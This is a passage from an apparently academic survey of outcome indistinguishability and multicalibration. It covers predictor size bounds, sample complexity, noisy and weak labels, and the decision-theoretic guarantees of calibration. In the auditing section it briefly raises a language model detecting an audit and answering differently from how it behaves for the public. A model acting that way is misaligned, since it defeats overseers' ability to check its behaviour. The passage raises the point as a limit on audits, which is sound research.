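Each round reduces the average squared distance between p and p* by at least 3ε²/4. This distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there are at most 1/(3ε²) rounds, or 33 when ε = 0.1. When distinguishers can query the predictor, they query its current version.

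The size of the resulting predictor differs between levels, although the number of rounds is the same. In the table below, s is the circuit size of each distinguisher, q is the number of queries it can make, and d is the number of bits of data recorded about each case.

| Access | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|
| None | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

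For the first two rows, each round adds at most about 3s to the circuit, so after 33 rounds the predictor is at most about 100 times as large as a distinguisher. With oracle access, the new predictor has to reproduce the distinguisher's q queries to the old predictor, so it contains up to 2q + 1 copies of the old one. If each distinguisher makes ten queries, the predictor's size can grow by a factor of 21 per round, and the upper bound after 33 rounds is more than 10⁴³ times s.

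The bound for code access is larger still because distinguishers are allowed more computation as the predictor's code gets longer. Each round adds a distinguisher's computation to the code, which allows the next distinguisher to do even more. If the allowed computation grows only slowly with code length, the bound is much smaller. For instance, if it grows roughly as the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough.

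These are upper limits, and a cleverer construction might do better, though there is little room for improvement at the two lower levels. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that basic OI is the same problem as one that cryptographers had already studied. In that problem, an attacker learns a few bits related to a secret, and the leak is harmless if a simple program could have faked those bits without any attacker noticing. A known result about such programs implies that a predictor satisfying basic OI must sometimes run distinguishers about 1/ε² times to make one prediction. The result applies only to predictors that use the distinguishers as black boxes and run them only on the case in question, as all the published methods do. Predictors of this kind can't be simpler than the tests they pass, whereas one fixed pseudorandom generator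 can pass tests that take far longer to run than the generator itself.

### How queries help a weak tester

Dwork and colleagues show that outcome indistinguishability with oracle access sometimes requires a very large predictor. Their proof also shows how a supervisor can use a model's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones.

It uses the problem of counting cliques. A clique is a set of points in a network in which every pair is joined, such as a set of people who all know each other. With every known method, the time needed to count cliques of size k among n people rises steeply with k. But the count is easy to work out from counts of smaller cliques. For each person, we count the cliques of size k − 1 among that person's acquaintances. Adding the person to any of these makes a clique of size k. The total over all people counts each clique of size k k times, once for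 each member, so we divide it by k. For example, if four people all know each other, each has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The total is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the number of triangles, 4.

Dwork and colleagues construct a world in which each case is a network and a clique size, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact about the number of cliques of that size. The supervisor has one distinguisher for each size, and the argument covers the sizes one at a time, from smallest to largest.

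1. For the smallest size, the distinguisher counts the cliques itself and outputs 1 if the outcome is correct. Real outcomes are always correct. A predictor can therefore pass only if its simulated outcomes are almost always correct, which requires predictions close to the right answer, 0 or 1, on nearly all of these cases.
2. For the next size, the distinguisher makes a smaller network of each person's acquaintances, queries the predictor about the smaller cliques in it, and combines the answers as above. The predictor has to be reliable on smaller cliques to pass step 1, so this gives the correct count. The distinguisher then outputs 1 if the outcome agrees with it.
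3. To pass this check as well, the predictor has to be right about the larger cliques. The next distinguisher can then query it about those, and so on.

Suppose a supervisor wants to check a count of the 12-person cliques in a network of 1,000 people. Counting them directly by examining every set of 12 people would mean going through about 2 × 10²⁷ sets. With query access, she only has to query the model on about 1,000 smaller networks, several times each. With sample access, she would see the network, the outcome and the prediction, but she would have to count the cliques herself to find out whether the outcome was right.

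Passing a distinguisher only forces the predictor to be right on most cases, so the supervisor's queries might fall on cases where it is wrong. To avoid this, the distinguishers use a method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018, which turns a question about any particular network into questions about several randomly generated ones. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely. If the predictor is right on at least 94% of random cases at one size, passing the next distinguisher forces it to be right on at least 94% at the next size too, so the errors don't build up.

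By the end, the predictor must be able to count the largest cliques, although none of the distinguishers can do so unaided. If counting cliques of size k among n people takes time at least n^(ck) for some constant c, then no substantially faster predictor can pass at tolerance ε = 1/(100k), even though each distinguisher runs in time about n³ and makes about n queries. So the exponent in the predictor's running time has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, whereas in the general construction it grows in proportion to 1/ε².

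The assumption about cliques is unproved but plausible, because a method whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. If the two classes differ, there is a world in which no fast predictor can pass a particular set of fast distinguishers with oracle access. The conclusion is weaker, though, because the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get larger, and no efficient procedure can compute the outcomes.

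When a supervisor has only sample access, the difficulty of passing her tests depends on the tests and not on the world. These results show that the world also matters once she can query the predictor. In some worlds, a predictor needs nearly as much computation to pass simple tests as it would to compute p*.

### What this means for auditors

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should "at the very least have query access" to the algorithms they inspect, such as those US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. An auditor who can query an algorithm can run significantly stronger tests than one with the same computing power who has only past predictions and outcomes.

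The result is encouraging for the supervision of AI systems because it shows that a supervisor can sometimes check answers she couldn't have worked out herself. But the proof requires a task in which she can check the easiest questions directly, combine answers to easier questions into answers to harder ones, and turn any question into random ones. Counting cliques and some other mathematical problems meet these conditions. Predicting whether a tumor will spread doesn't, because no known calculation combines forecasts for other patients into the right answer for this one. So we can't infer from the theorem how much an auditor would gain from querying an ordinary medical or legal model. A later section covers proposals to use a second AI to break questions down when the supervisor can't.

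The proof also assumes that the predictor is a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same question no matter who asks or why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, where they can run a system and see its outputs, partly because this gives evidence about the specific system under audit. It also says the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the system treats an auditor's questions like anyone else's. If a language model can detect an audit and answer differently, the auditor learns about a different function from the one the public uses.

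The theorem also doesn't show that queries are enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need a model's internals, so that they can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it. It also recommends access to development documents, including the results of the developer's own evaluations. OI theory can't settle whether auditors need this access, because its lower bounds show that queries are more powerful than a list of predictions, but not that reading the code is more powerful than making queries. OI also measures average behavior, so a bad failure on one case in a million adds at most 0.000001 to any distinguisher's advantage, even though an auditor looking for dangerous behavior may care about that case.

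### A distinguisher is not a test to pass

Forecasting researchers usually describe their checks as tests that a forecaster wants to pass. They normally choose tests, such as calibration, that the true probabilities would pass with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. With a distinguisher, the predictor's simulated outcomes should produce 1s about as often as real outcomes do, and neither a 1 nor a 0 counts as passing.

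Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a distinguisher that examines many files from two groups. It estimates the average outcome in each group, then outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between the averages, and otherwise outputs 1. In the earlier sepsis example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men develop sepsis, and the predictor gives everyone 50%. On real files, the difference is 0.6, so the distinguisher outputs 1 only 40% of the time. On simulated files, the two averages are nearly equal, so it outputs 1 almost every time. The gap between 40% and almost 100% shows that the predictor is wrong, even though the predictor would do better than reality if a 1 meant a pass.

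The equivalence with multicalibration turns distinguishers that examine one file at a time into calibration tests, which the true probabilities always pass. It can also help with distinguishers that examine many files. Suppose a distinguisher examines 1,000 files at once and has an advantage of 0.1. If we start with 1,000 real files and replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, the probability that it outputs 1 changes by 0.1 in total, or an average of 0.0001 per replacement. A distinguisher that receives one file can therefore get an advantage of 0.0001 by preparing the other 999 files itself and putting its own file in a randomly chosen position. So if no single-file distinguisher of this kind has an advantage greater than ε/m, no distinguisher that examines m files has an advantage greater than ε.

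*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) applies a similar argument to programs that use a labeled sample to test whether the function that produced the labels has some property. If we replace the true function with a simpler one that satisfies basic OI for suitable distinguishers, such a program accepts about as often as before.

### Why not compare the predictions themselves?

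OI compares real outcomes with simulated ones. A more direct standard, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, would compare the predictions with the true probabilities. The distinguisher receives a patient's data and real outcome, along with either the true probability p*(x) or the prediction p(x), and tries to tell which it has.

This requirement is too strong, because a simple distinguisher can then detect almost any error. It outputs 0 with probability |y − p| and 1 otherwise, where p is the number it received. Suppose every patient's outcome is already certain, so that p*(x) is always 0 or 1 and equals y. The distinguisher then always outputs 1 when it receives p*(x), but when it receives p(x) it outputs 0 with probability equal to the average distance between p and p*. A predictor can therefore pass with tolerance ε only if it is within ε of p* on average.

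For patients whose outcomes nobody can predict efficiently, a prediction of 50% passes every efficient distinguisher under OI. Here it fails by 0.5, and every other efficiently computable predictor fails by about as much. If p* is only within τ of 0 or 1 on average, the predictor still has to be within 4τ + ε of p*. Some restriction of this kind on p* is necessary, because if every patient's true chance were 50%, this distinguisher would output 0 half the time whatever number it received, and so would detect nothing.

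Another objection is that nobody can run the comparison in practice, because nobody has p*(x) to give to the distinguisher. Many checks don't need it, however. Some distinguishers respond only to whether the outcomes fit the stated probabilities, and output 1 equally often whenever those probabilities are correct, whatever their values. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for these distinguishers, prediction indistinguishability and OI with sample access are equivalent up to a factor of three in the tolerance. Calibration tests are in this class, so a supervisor who runs them using only recorded outcomes loses little by not knowing the true probabilities.

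## How much data, computation and label quality do the tests need?

A supervisor needs correctly recorded outcomes and enough computing power to find the groups on which a predictor is wrong. She does not need to know the true probabilities.

### What multicalibration costs in data

Plain calibration needs few labeled cases. If a predictor gives every case the same estimate of the base rate, its ECE is the error in that estimate. The average of n outcomes is usually within 1/√n of the true average, so getting an ECE of at most ε takes about 1/ε² labeled cases, or 400 when ε = 0.05.

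*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ cases, or 8,000 when ε = 0.05. It uses the definition that weights each group's ECE by the group's size. The result leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so 8,000 is only a rough guide.

The cube arises because a predictor that separates cases has to use many values. If the values are ε apart, there are about 1/ε of them, and estimating the average outcome to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases for each level set, or about 1/ε³ in total. Using fewer values would require less data, but rounding the predictions would cause errors larger than ε.

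A predictor that gives everyone the base rate avoids this problem. A proof that 1/ε³ cases are necessary therefore needs a collection of groups that rules out such shortcuts. The following argument omits logarithmic factors.

1. Imagine about 1/ε equally common kinds of case, arranged in a row so that the true rate rises from each kind to the next. A hidden pattern shifts each rate by a small amount, on the order of ε.
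2. Take any predicted value v. Since the rates rise along the row, v is too low for the kinds after some point and too high for the kinds before it. These errors can cancel over the whole row, but not on a group that stops at that point. Combinations of a small number of groups can closely imitate every group of this form, so a predictor that is multicalibrated on those few groups must be close to the true rates on average.
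3. Any two possible patterns differ in many places, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. Predictions this close to the true rates therefore reveal which pattern is the real one.
4. Detecting a shift of ε in one rate takes about 1/ε² observations, and there are about 1/ε rates. Nobody can identify the pattern from far fewer than 1/ε³ cases, so nobody can reliably produce a multicalibrated predictor from so few either.

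There is an exception when the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. A set of k groups divides the population into at most 2ᵏ cells, according to which groups each case belongs to. A predictor can predict the average outcome in each cell, which takes about 2ᵏ/ε² cases to learn. With three groups there are at most eight cells, so multicalibration needs little more data than plain calibration. With 20 groups there can be more than a million cells, and this method needs too much data to be practical.

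To achieve an ECE of ε, the original algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases, which is 1.28 billion when ε = 0.05. Methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to 1/ε⁴, or 160,000, and a 2025 method reduced it to 1/ε³. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the original algorithm's guarantee covers small patches that hardly affect the ECE.

### The price of adding tests

The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The chance that a sample is misleading about a given test falls exponentially as the sample grows, so a modestly larger sample is enough to keep the chance of being misled on any of the tests small.

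Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, apply this to outcome indistinguishability. Each of their tests gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, based on its data and its prediction, and compares the weighted averages of the predictions and the outcomes. For a finite list of such tests, a predictor that passes them all takes about

log(number of tests)/ε²

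labeled cases. When ε = 0.05, that is about 2,800 cases for 1,000 tests and 5,500 for a million.

The same formula explains the cost of multicalibration. The ECE adds up the absolute gaps at all the predicted values, which is the same as choosing a plus or minus sign for each value so as to make the total as large as possible. With 1/ε values there are 2^(1/ε) ways to choose the signs, and each is a separate test. Multicalibration on k groups therefore amounts to k · 2^(1/ε) tests. The logarithm of this number is roughly log k + 1/ε, and dividing by ε² gives

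log k/ε² + 1/ε³.

For the lender with 77,520 groups, the first term is about 4,500 and the second is 8,000. Most of the data is needed for calibration at every predicted value rather than to cover the many groups. A supervisor who can list the comparisons that matter to her can do without much of this data.

Earlier methods that needed only 1/ε³ cases produced randomized predictors, which draw each prediction at random. Two patients with identical records could get different risk estimates, and an auditor who repeated a query could get a different answer. Fixing the draws in advance can ruin the calibration, as Noarov and Roth show with an example. Two kinds of case are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. The predictor gives the first kind 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It gives the second kind 2/3 two-thirds of the time and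 1/3 otherwise. One-third of the cases given 1/3 then have outcome 1, as do two-thirds of the cases given 2/3, so the ECE is zero. If each kind always gets the same one of these two predictions, the ECE is at least 1/6.

The solution is to use the data to estimate a range for the average outcome of each recurring case, and to keep the predictions near that range. This leaves little randomness in the predictions for common cases, and the random draws for rare cases roughly average out. The resulting predictor is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same prediction for the same case, and it needs no more data than a randomized one. The best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶ cases.

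A weaker standard needs even less data. It requires predictors to be calibrated overall and multiaccurate on the groups, but doesn't require calibration within each group. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show that this standard takes about log k/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 cases and is enough for several purposes that once seemed to require multicalibration. Randomized predictors need less data than fixed ones to meet it, which is not true of multicalibration.

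The table leaves out the cost of adding groups, along with constants and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Labeled cases | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^2.5 | 320 | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 10 million | 1.3 billion | 100 trillion |

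### Forecasting in sequence, and forecasting more than a rate

A forecaster may have to predict T outcomes one at a time, with no assumption about how they arise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method's total multicalibration error is at least about T^(2/3). Existing methods match this bound up to logarithmic factors. For a million predictions, the bound is about 10,000, or an average error of about one percentage point. Multicalibration is strictly harder than plain calibration, for which the total error can be kept to a slightly smaller power of T.

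In the proof, each day's data reveal the true probability of rain, and the days fall into three groups, depending on whether the forecast is well above that probability, well below it, or close to it. A forecaster who often strays from the true probability builds up error on one of the first two groups. One who stays close spreads the forecasts over about T^(1/3) values, and chance variation in the weather causes error to build up on the third group. If groups can depend only on the day's data, and not on the forecast, a fixed number of them makes the problem harder than plain calibration by at most a constant factor, so the proof needs a number of groups that grows slowly with T, roughly as (log T)^3.

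Predicting more about each outcome also takes more data. Suppose one kind of patient always stays in the hospital for one day and another always stays for two. The variance is zero for each kind, but if they are equally common, it is 1/4 for the two together. A predictor that gives only the variance would correctly predict zero for each kind, but this puts both in the same level set, where the variance is 1/4. Predicting the mean as well separates them. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating k linked quantities of this sort takes about 1/ε^(k+2) cases when k is at least 2 and the distributions meet certain conditions. For the mean, the variance and the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), this is about 3.2 million cases when ε = 0.05.

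### Why rare groups need so many cases

The size-weighted definition allows larger errors in smaller groups, so a useful guarantee for a small group requires a tiny ε. Keeping the error below 0.05 within a group that makes up 0.1% of cases requires ε = 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 8 trillion.

Checking one named group directly is much cheaper. Estimating its average outcome to within 0.05, with about 95% confidence, takes roughly 1/0.05² = 400 members. Only one case in 1,000 is a member, so a random sample needs roughly

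1/(0.001 × 0.0025) = 400,000

labeled cases. This is enough only to compare the group's average prediction with its average outcome. Making the same comparison at each of ten equally common predicted values would take 4 million cases.

If the supervisor can recognize the group's members from their records, she can search 400,000 unlabeled records and pay for only 400 labels. This helps a lot when an expert has to mark each answer from a language model and unmarked answers are plentiful. Searching doesn't solve the problem when cases are scarce, though. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year sees about ten members of such a group in that time, so it would take 40 years to see 400.

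Checking many groups again raises the number of members needed in each. If the supervisor tests the lender's 77,520 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, she should expect nearly 3,900 false alarms even from a perfect predictor. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all the groups below 5% takes about 2,500 members per group instead of 400.

### Finding the group on which a predictor is wrong

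The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the time needed to check the groups one by one grows with the number itself. Suppose we record 100 yes-or-no facts about each case, and define each group by fixing the answers to any number of them and ignoring the rest. There are 3¹⁰⁰ such groups, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. When ε = 0.05, the formula above gives only about 52,000 labeled cases, and deciding whether a case belongs to a given group takes at most 100 comparisons, but no computer could check every group.

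The patching algorithm therefore needs a faster way to find a group that fails. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding one is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner receives labeled cases and is guaranteed that membership in some group in the collection correlates with the labels. It has to find a rule that also correlates with the labels, but the rule doesn't have to be a group in the collection. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any group exactly, and "weak" means that the rule's correlation can be much smaller than the group's.

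A fast weak learner gives us a fast way to correct a predictor. We take the cases that share a prediction and label each with its outcome minus that prediction. If that prediction is too low for some group, its members have positive labels on average, so membership correlates with the labels. The learner then finds a rule that also correlates with the labels, and shifting the predictions slightly in the direction of that rule brings them closer to p*.

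Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration gives a fast weak learner. Suppose an unknown group in the collection contains half of all cases, and the label is 1 for 60% of its members and 40% of everyone else. We treat the labels as outcomes and produce a multicalibrated predictor. If calibration is exact, its predictions average 60% on the group and 40% elsewhere, so their variance is at least 0.1² = 0.01. For any calibrated predictor, the covariance between predictions and outcomes equals the variance of the predictions, because the average outcome at each predicted value is that value. The predictions therefore correlate with the labels, which is all that weak learning requires.

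Finding a failing test can be as hard as breaking a cipher. Suppose each group consists of the cases for which a cipher with a particular secret key outputs 1. Anyone who has the key can quickly decide whether a case belongs to the group. If the outcomes are the cipher's outputs under one unknown key, a predictor that gives everyone 50% is off by 50 points on every case. One test in the supervisor's class would reveal this, but to find it she would have to break the cipher. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that the time needed for multicalibration can grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A supervisor may thus be able to run any single test in her class but have no feasible way to find the one that fails, so a search that finds no failure doesn't establish that the predictor is multicalibrated on the class.

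In practice, people search large collections with an optimizer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can access a collection only through an optimizer, which receives weighted cases and returns the group with the largest total weight. Let d be the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. A learner that can go through the entire collection needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labeled cases, while one that relies on the optimizer needs about d/ε³ when d is at least about 1/ε. With ε = 0.05 and d = 400, these formulas give 168,000 and 3.2 million cases. Relying on the optimizer therefore reduces computation but requires more data, although earlier methods that relied on an optimizer needed at least 1/ε⁷ cases.

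Okoroafor also proves that measuring an existing predictor's error can be harder than training a new predictor. To find the largest ECE in any group, an auditor has to find the group and the direction of error (too high or too low) at each predicted value that together give the largest total. With 20 predicted values, there are about a million combinations of directions, and the exact method calls the optimizer once for each. Even a close approximation is NP-hard for some collections of groups that the optimizer can search quickly, so it is widely believed that no fast method exists for them.

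The auditor can instead measure swap multicalibration, a stricter standard that allows a different group at each predicted value. She can then treat each value separately, which takes only 40 calls for 20 values. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a predictor with a low swap error also has a low ordinary error. But with 20 predicted values, d = 400 and ε = 0.05, this method again needs about 3.2 million labeled cases instead of 168,000.

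### Labels that are wrong at a known rate

All of these figures assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that whoever records the outcomes flips each one with probability η, regardless of the case. A true 1 stays 1 with probability 1 − η, and a true 0 becomes 1 with probability η, so

observed rate = (1 − η)p* + η(1 − p*) = η + (1 − 2η)p*.

If each label is flipped with probability η = 0.1, a true rate of 90% gives an observed rate of 82%. A predictor that correctly gives 90% then seems eight points too confident, and recalibrating it to these labels would make it worse. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A supervisor who knows η can recover the true rate as (observed rate − η)/(1 − 2η).

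The correction magnifies chance errors by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), so the data needed grows by up to the square of that factor. For the rare group above, it grows from 400,000 cases to 625,000 when η = 0.1 and to 10 million when η = 0.4. When η = 0.5, the labels contain no information. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the supervisor needs to know only the average error rate within each bin of predictions, not which labels are wrong.

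*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) extends the correction to annotators who mislabel true 0s and true 1s at different rates. If an annotator answers 1 for a fraction a of true 0s and a fraction b of true 1s, the observed rate of 1s is a + (b − a)p*, and the supervisor can solve for p* in the same way.

She can sometimes estimate a and b without any correct labels by comparing annotators. Suppose two annotators label the same cases, and she divides the cases into a half with high predictions and a half with low predictions. The six unknowns are each annotator's two error rates and the share of true 1s in each half. In each half, she can count how often the first annotator answers 1, how often the second does, and how often both do, which gives her six frequencies. These determine the unknowns if both annotators do better than chance, the two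 halves have different shares of true 1s, and the annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. With three annotators, she doesn't need to divide the cases.

Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four datasets, using two to four artificial annotators with fixed error rates. They recalibrated existing predictors by replacing the predictions in each bin with an average label, then measured the ECE against the original labels of separate cases. Recalibrating with corrected labels lowered the ECE on all four datasets, while uncorrected labels raised it on three. On census income data, the ECE started at 6.6 percentage points, rose to 9.2 with uncorrected labels and fell to 0.8 with corrected ones. Correction didn't always help with a simpler method that only makes all predictions more or less confident. On one medical dataset, that method raised the ECE from 10.7 to 12.1 points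 even with corrected labels.

They also used real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. Recalibrating to the average human answer reduced the ECE measured against those answers from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but increased the ECE measured against the reference labels.

*LWCal* (2026) likewise finds standard recalibration methods unreliable when labels are corrupt. It gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions on held-out cases. This may suit a developer with a good model, but it discards some of the evidence that would show a supervisor where the model is confidently wrong.

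### Testing without ordinary labels

Sometimes a supervisor has no ordinary labels. For example, a hospital may have records of confirmed cases of a disease, plus a sample of patients whose status nobody has checked. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to run multicalibration tests on such data.

Suppose 5% of all patients have the disease, and 20% of the confirmed cases belong to a certain patch. Patients in the patch who have the disease then make up 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all patients. If the patch contains 4% of all patients and the predictor gives each of them a 15% risk, its predictions imply only 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.6%. The true rate in the patch is 0.01 / 0.04 = 25%, so the predictions are ten percentage points too low. The supervisor can calculate this without knowing which unchecked patients are ill.

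The calculation relies on her belief that 5% of patients have the disease. If she believed that only 3% had it, she would calculate 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6%, and the error would disappear. The calculation also assumes that confirmed cases are typical of everyone with the disease, which is false if doctors mostly test patients with severe symptoms.

Futami and Ishida derive similar tests for two other kinds of data: a pair of unlabeled samples with different known proportions of 1s, and a sample of only cases with outcome 1, each with its true probability of that outcome. Their correction algorithm needs about log(number of tests)/ε⁴ cases from each source, the same dependence on ε as comparable methods that use correct labels.

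The experiments used weak labels made from fully labeled data, so the results could be checked. Four tabular datasets, six kinds of predictor and ten random seeds gave 240 runs with ordinary labels and 720 for each setup that used the three kinds of weak label. The first two kinds of weak label gave estimates close to those from ordinary labels. The third was less reliable, probably because another model had supplied the probabilities. Correcting predictors with weak labels often reduced their true multicalibration error, including for some predictors trained on ordinary labels. The correction also worked on larger image and text models without a large loss of accuracy.

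These experiments used known proportions, which a supervisor may have to estimate. With two unlabeled samples, mistakes in the estimates can cause more error when the two proportions are closer together. If 60% of one sample and 40% of the other have outcome 1, and each estimate is off by one percentage point, Futami and Ishida's bound on the resulting error is about 0.2. If the proportions are 90% and 10%, the bound for the same mistakes is about 0.05.

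### When the labeler's mistakes depend on the case

None of these corrections is reliable if the mistakes depend on the case in an unknown way. Suppose a reviewer marks 1,000 answers from a language model. On 800 routine questions, the model gets 90% right and the reviewer makes no mistakes. On the other 200, which are harder, the model gets 30% right and gives plausible wrong answers to another 60%. The reviewer can't tell the plausible wrong answers from the right ones, so she marks 90% of the answers to the harder questions as correct.

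The tests check agreement with the reviewer rather than with the facts, so they now pass a predictor that gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. It passes on both kinds of question, even though it is 60 points too high on the hard ones. A predictor that gives the true rates, 90% and 30%, fails the test on hard questions by 60 points, and the patching algorithm would raise its 30% to 90%.

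Correcting for the reviewer's overall error rates fixes the average but not the rate for each kind of question. She accepts 120 of the 220 wrong answers and never rejects a right one. With these rates, Hanada and Futami's formula corrects the observed 90% to 78%, the true average over all 1,000 answers. But the observed rate is 90% for both routine and hard questions, so the formula gives 78% for both, which is 12 points too low for the routine questions and 48 points too high for the hard ones.

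Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers all accept the same plausible answers, their marks will be identical, and a method that infers error rates from disagreements will estimate their error rate as zero.

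## What does passing the tests guarantee, and what does it leave unchecked?

If the labels are correct, the supervisor has enough of them, and a predictor passes every test in her class, she can act as if its forecasts were true probabilities. No other decision rule based on those forecasts would do much better on average. If the test class includes the right groups, rules that use the recorded data wouldn't do much better either. But the guarantee covers only averages over sets of cases that she can test or closely approximate, so the predictor can be badly wrong on other sets.

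### Why it pays to trust a calibrated forecast

Trusting the forecasts lowers the payoff by at most 2ε if their ECE is at most ε and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues prove this by comparing the real world with a simulated one in which outcomes are drawn from the predictor's probabilities.

Let u(a, y) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is y. If the outcome is 1 with probability q, the expected payoff is

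u(a, q) = q · u(a, 1) + (1 − q) · u(a, 0).

Changing q by some amount changes this payoff by at most that amount, because u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) differ by at most 1.

A rule that uses only the forecast takes the same action a throughout a level set. If the forecast there is v and the observed rate is r, the rule's expected payoff on that level set is u(a, v) in the simulated world and u(a, r) in the real one. These differ by at most |r − v|. Averaged over all the level sets, |r − v| is the ECE, so the rule's real and simulated payoffs differ by at most ε.

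In the simulated world the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule does better than trusting them. For any rival rule,

real payoff of trusting
≥ simulated payoff of trusting − ε
≥ simulated payoff of the rival − ε
≥ real payoff of the rival − 2ε.

Gopalan and Hu show that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose the forecast is always 50%, the event happens 60% of the time, and a correct guess pays 1. The ECE is 0.1. Someone who trusts the forecast has no reason to prefer either guess, so she might always guess "no" and earn 0.4 on average. Always guessing "yes" would earn her 0.6, which is 0.2 more, or twice the ECE.

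The loss is often much smaller. If forecasts are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, and each is ten points too high, the ECE is again 0.1, but the loss from trusting them is at most about 0.011 in any decision. An error matters only if it moves the forecast across a threshold where the best action changes, and most forecasts are too far from any given threshold for a ten-point error to do that. In general, the largest loss in any decision is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

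This guarantee is hard to check on a finite record. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of perfectly calibrated forecasts that can take any value between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in the record are the same, so a rule chosen in hindsight could match each one to the outcome that followed. This rule appears to beat trusting the forecasts by at least 1/9 in squared error, however long the record is. So no measure of calibration error can both limit the loss from trusting the exact forecasts and shrink to zero on long records from a calibrated predictor.

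One solution is to change how people use the forecasts. If a decision maker rounds each forecast to a coarse grid and treats the rounded value as the true probability, many cases share each value, which lets the supervisor estimate the resulting loss. With ordinary rounding, a calibrated predictor's apparent error on T cases shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues designed a measure with softer bins, for which this error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate.

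Another approach is to compete only with rules that adjust the forecasts without changing their order. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that pool adjacent violators, a method from 1955, does this for every decision at once. The method sorts cases by forecast and merges neighbors wherever the observed rate falls as the forecast rises.

When forecasts come one at a time, it is also easier to guarantee that decision makers can trust them than to guarantee multicalibration. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) cites a method whose forecasts limit how much any decision maker could have gained in total by consistently replacing one action with another. For T yes-or-no forecasts, the limit is about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million forecasts, that is roughly 1,000, whereas no method can keep multicalibration error below about 10,000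 in the worst case.

### Testing only what affects a decision

Collina and colleagues point out that a doctor choosing between antibiotics, surgery and no treatment needs only three comparisons, one for each set of patients who would get the same treatment based on the forecasts. She doesn't need the forecast to be right at every value. If the average forecast matches the average outcome on each set, each treatment has the same average payoff there in the real and simulated worlds. She therefore can't gain by switching a whole set to another treatment, for example by giving surgery to everyone for whom she would have chosen antibiotics. The three comparisons don't rule out that she could gain by treating some patients in a set differently from others.

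Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this kind of standard decision calibration. It uses a class of loss functions, each giving a decision maker's loss for every combination of action and outcome. For each loss function, the predictor must give the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes under every decision rule that would be optimal for that or any other loss function in the class.

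A decision maker whose loss function is in the class therefore does at least as well by trusting the forecasts as by following any of the other rules. She can also work out her average loss in advance from the forecasts alone, which is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients.

The reduction in data is greatest when there are many possible outcomes. With ten possible diagnoses and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and full calibration requires enough patients to check every forecast the predictor uses. The number of forecasts grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues prove that if decision makers choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diagnoses. In their experiments on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, recalibrating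 neural networks in this way improved decisions and gave more accurate estimates of the losses.

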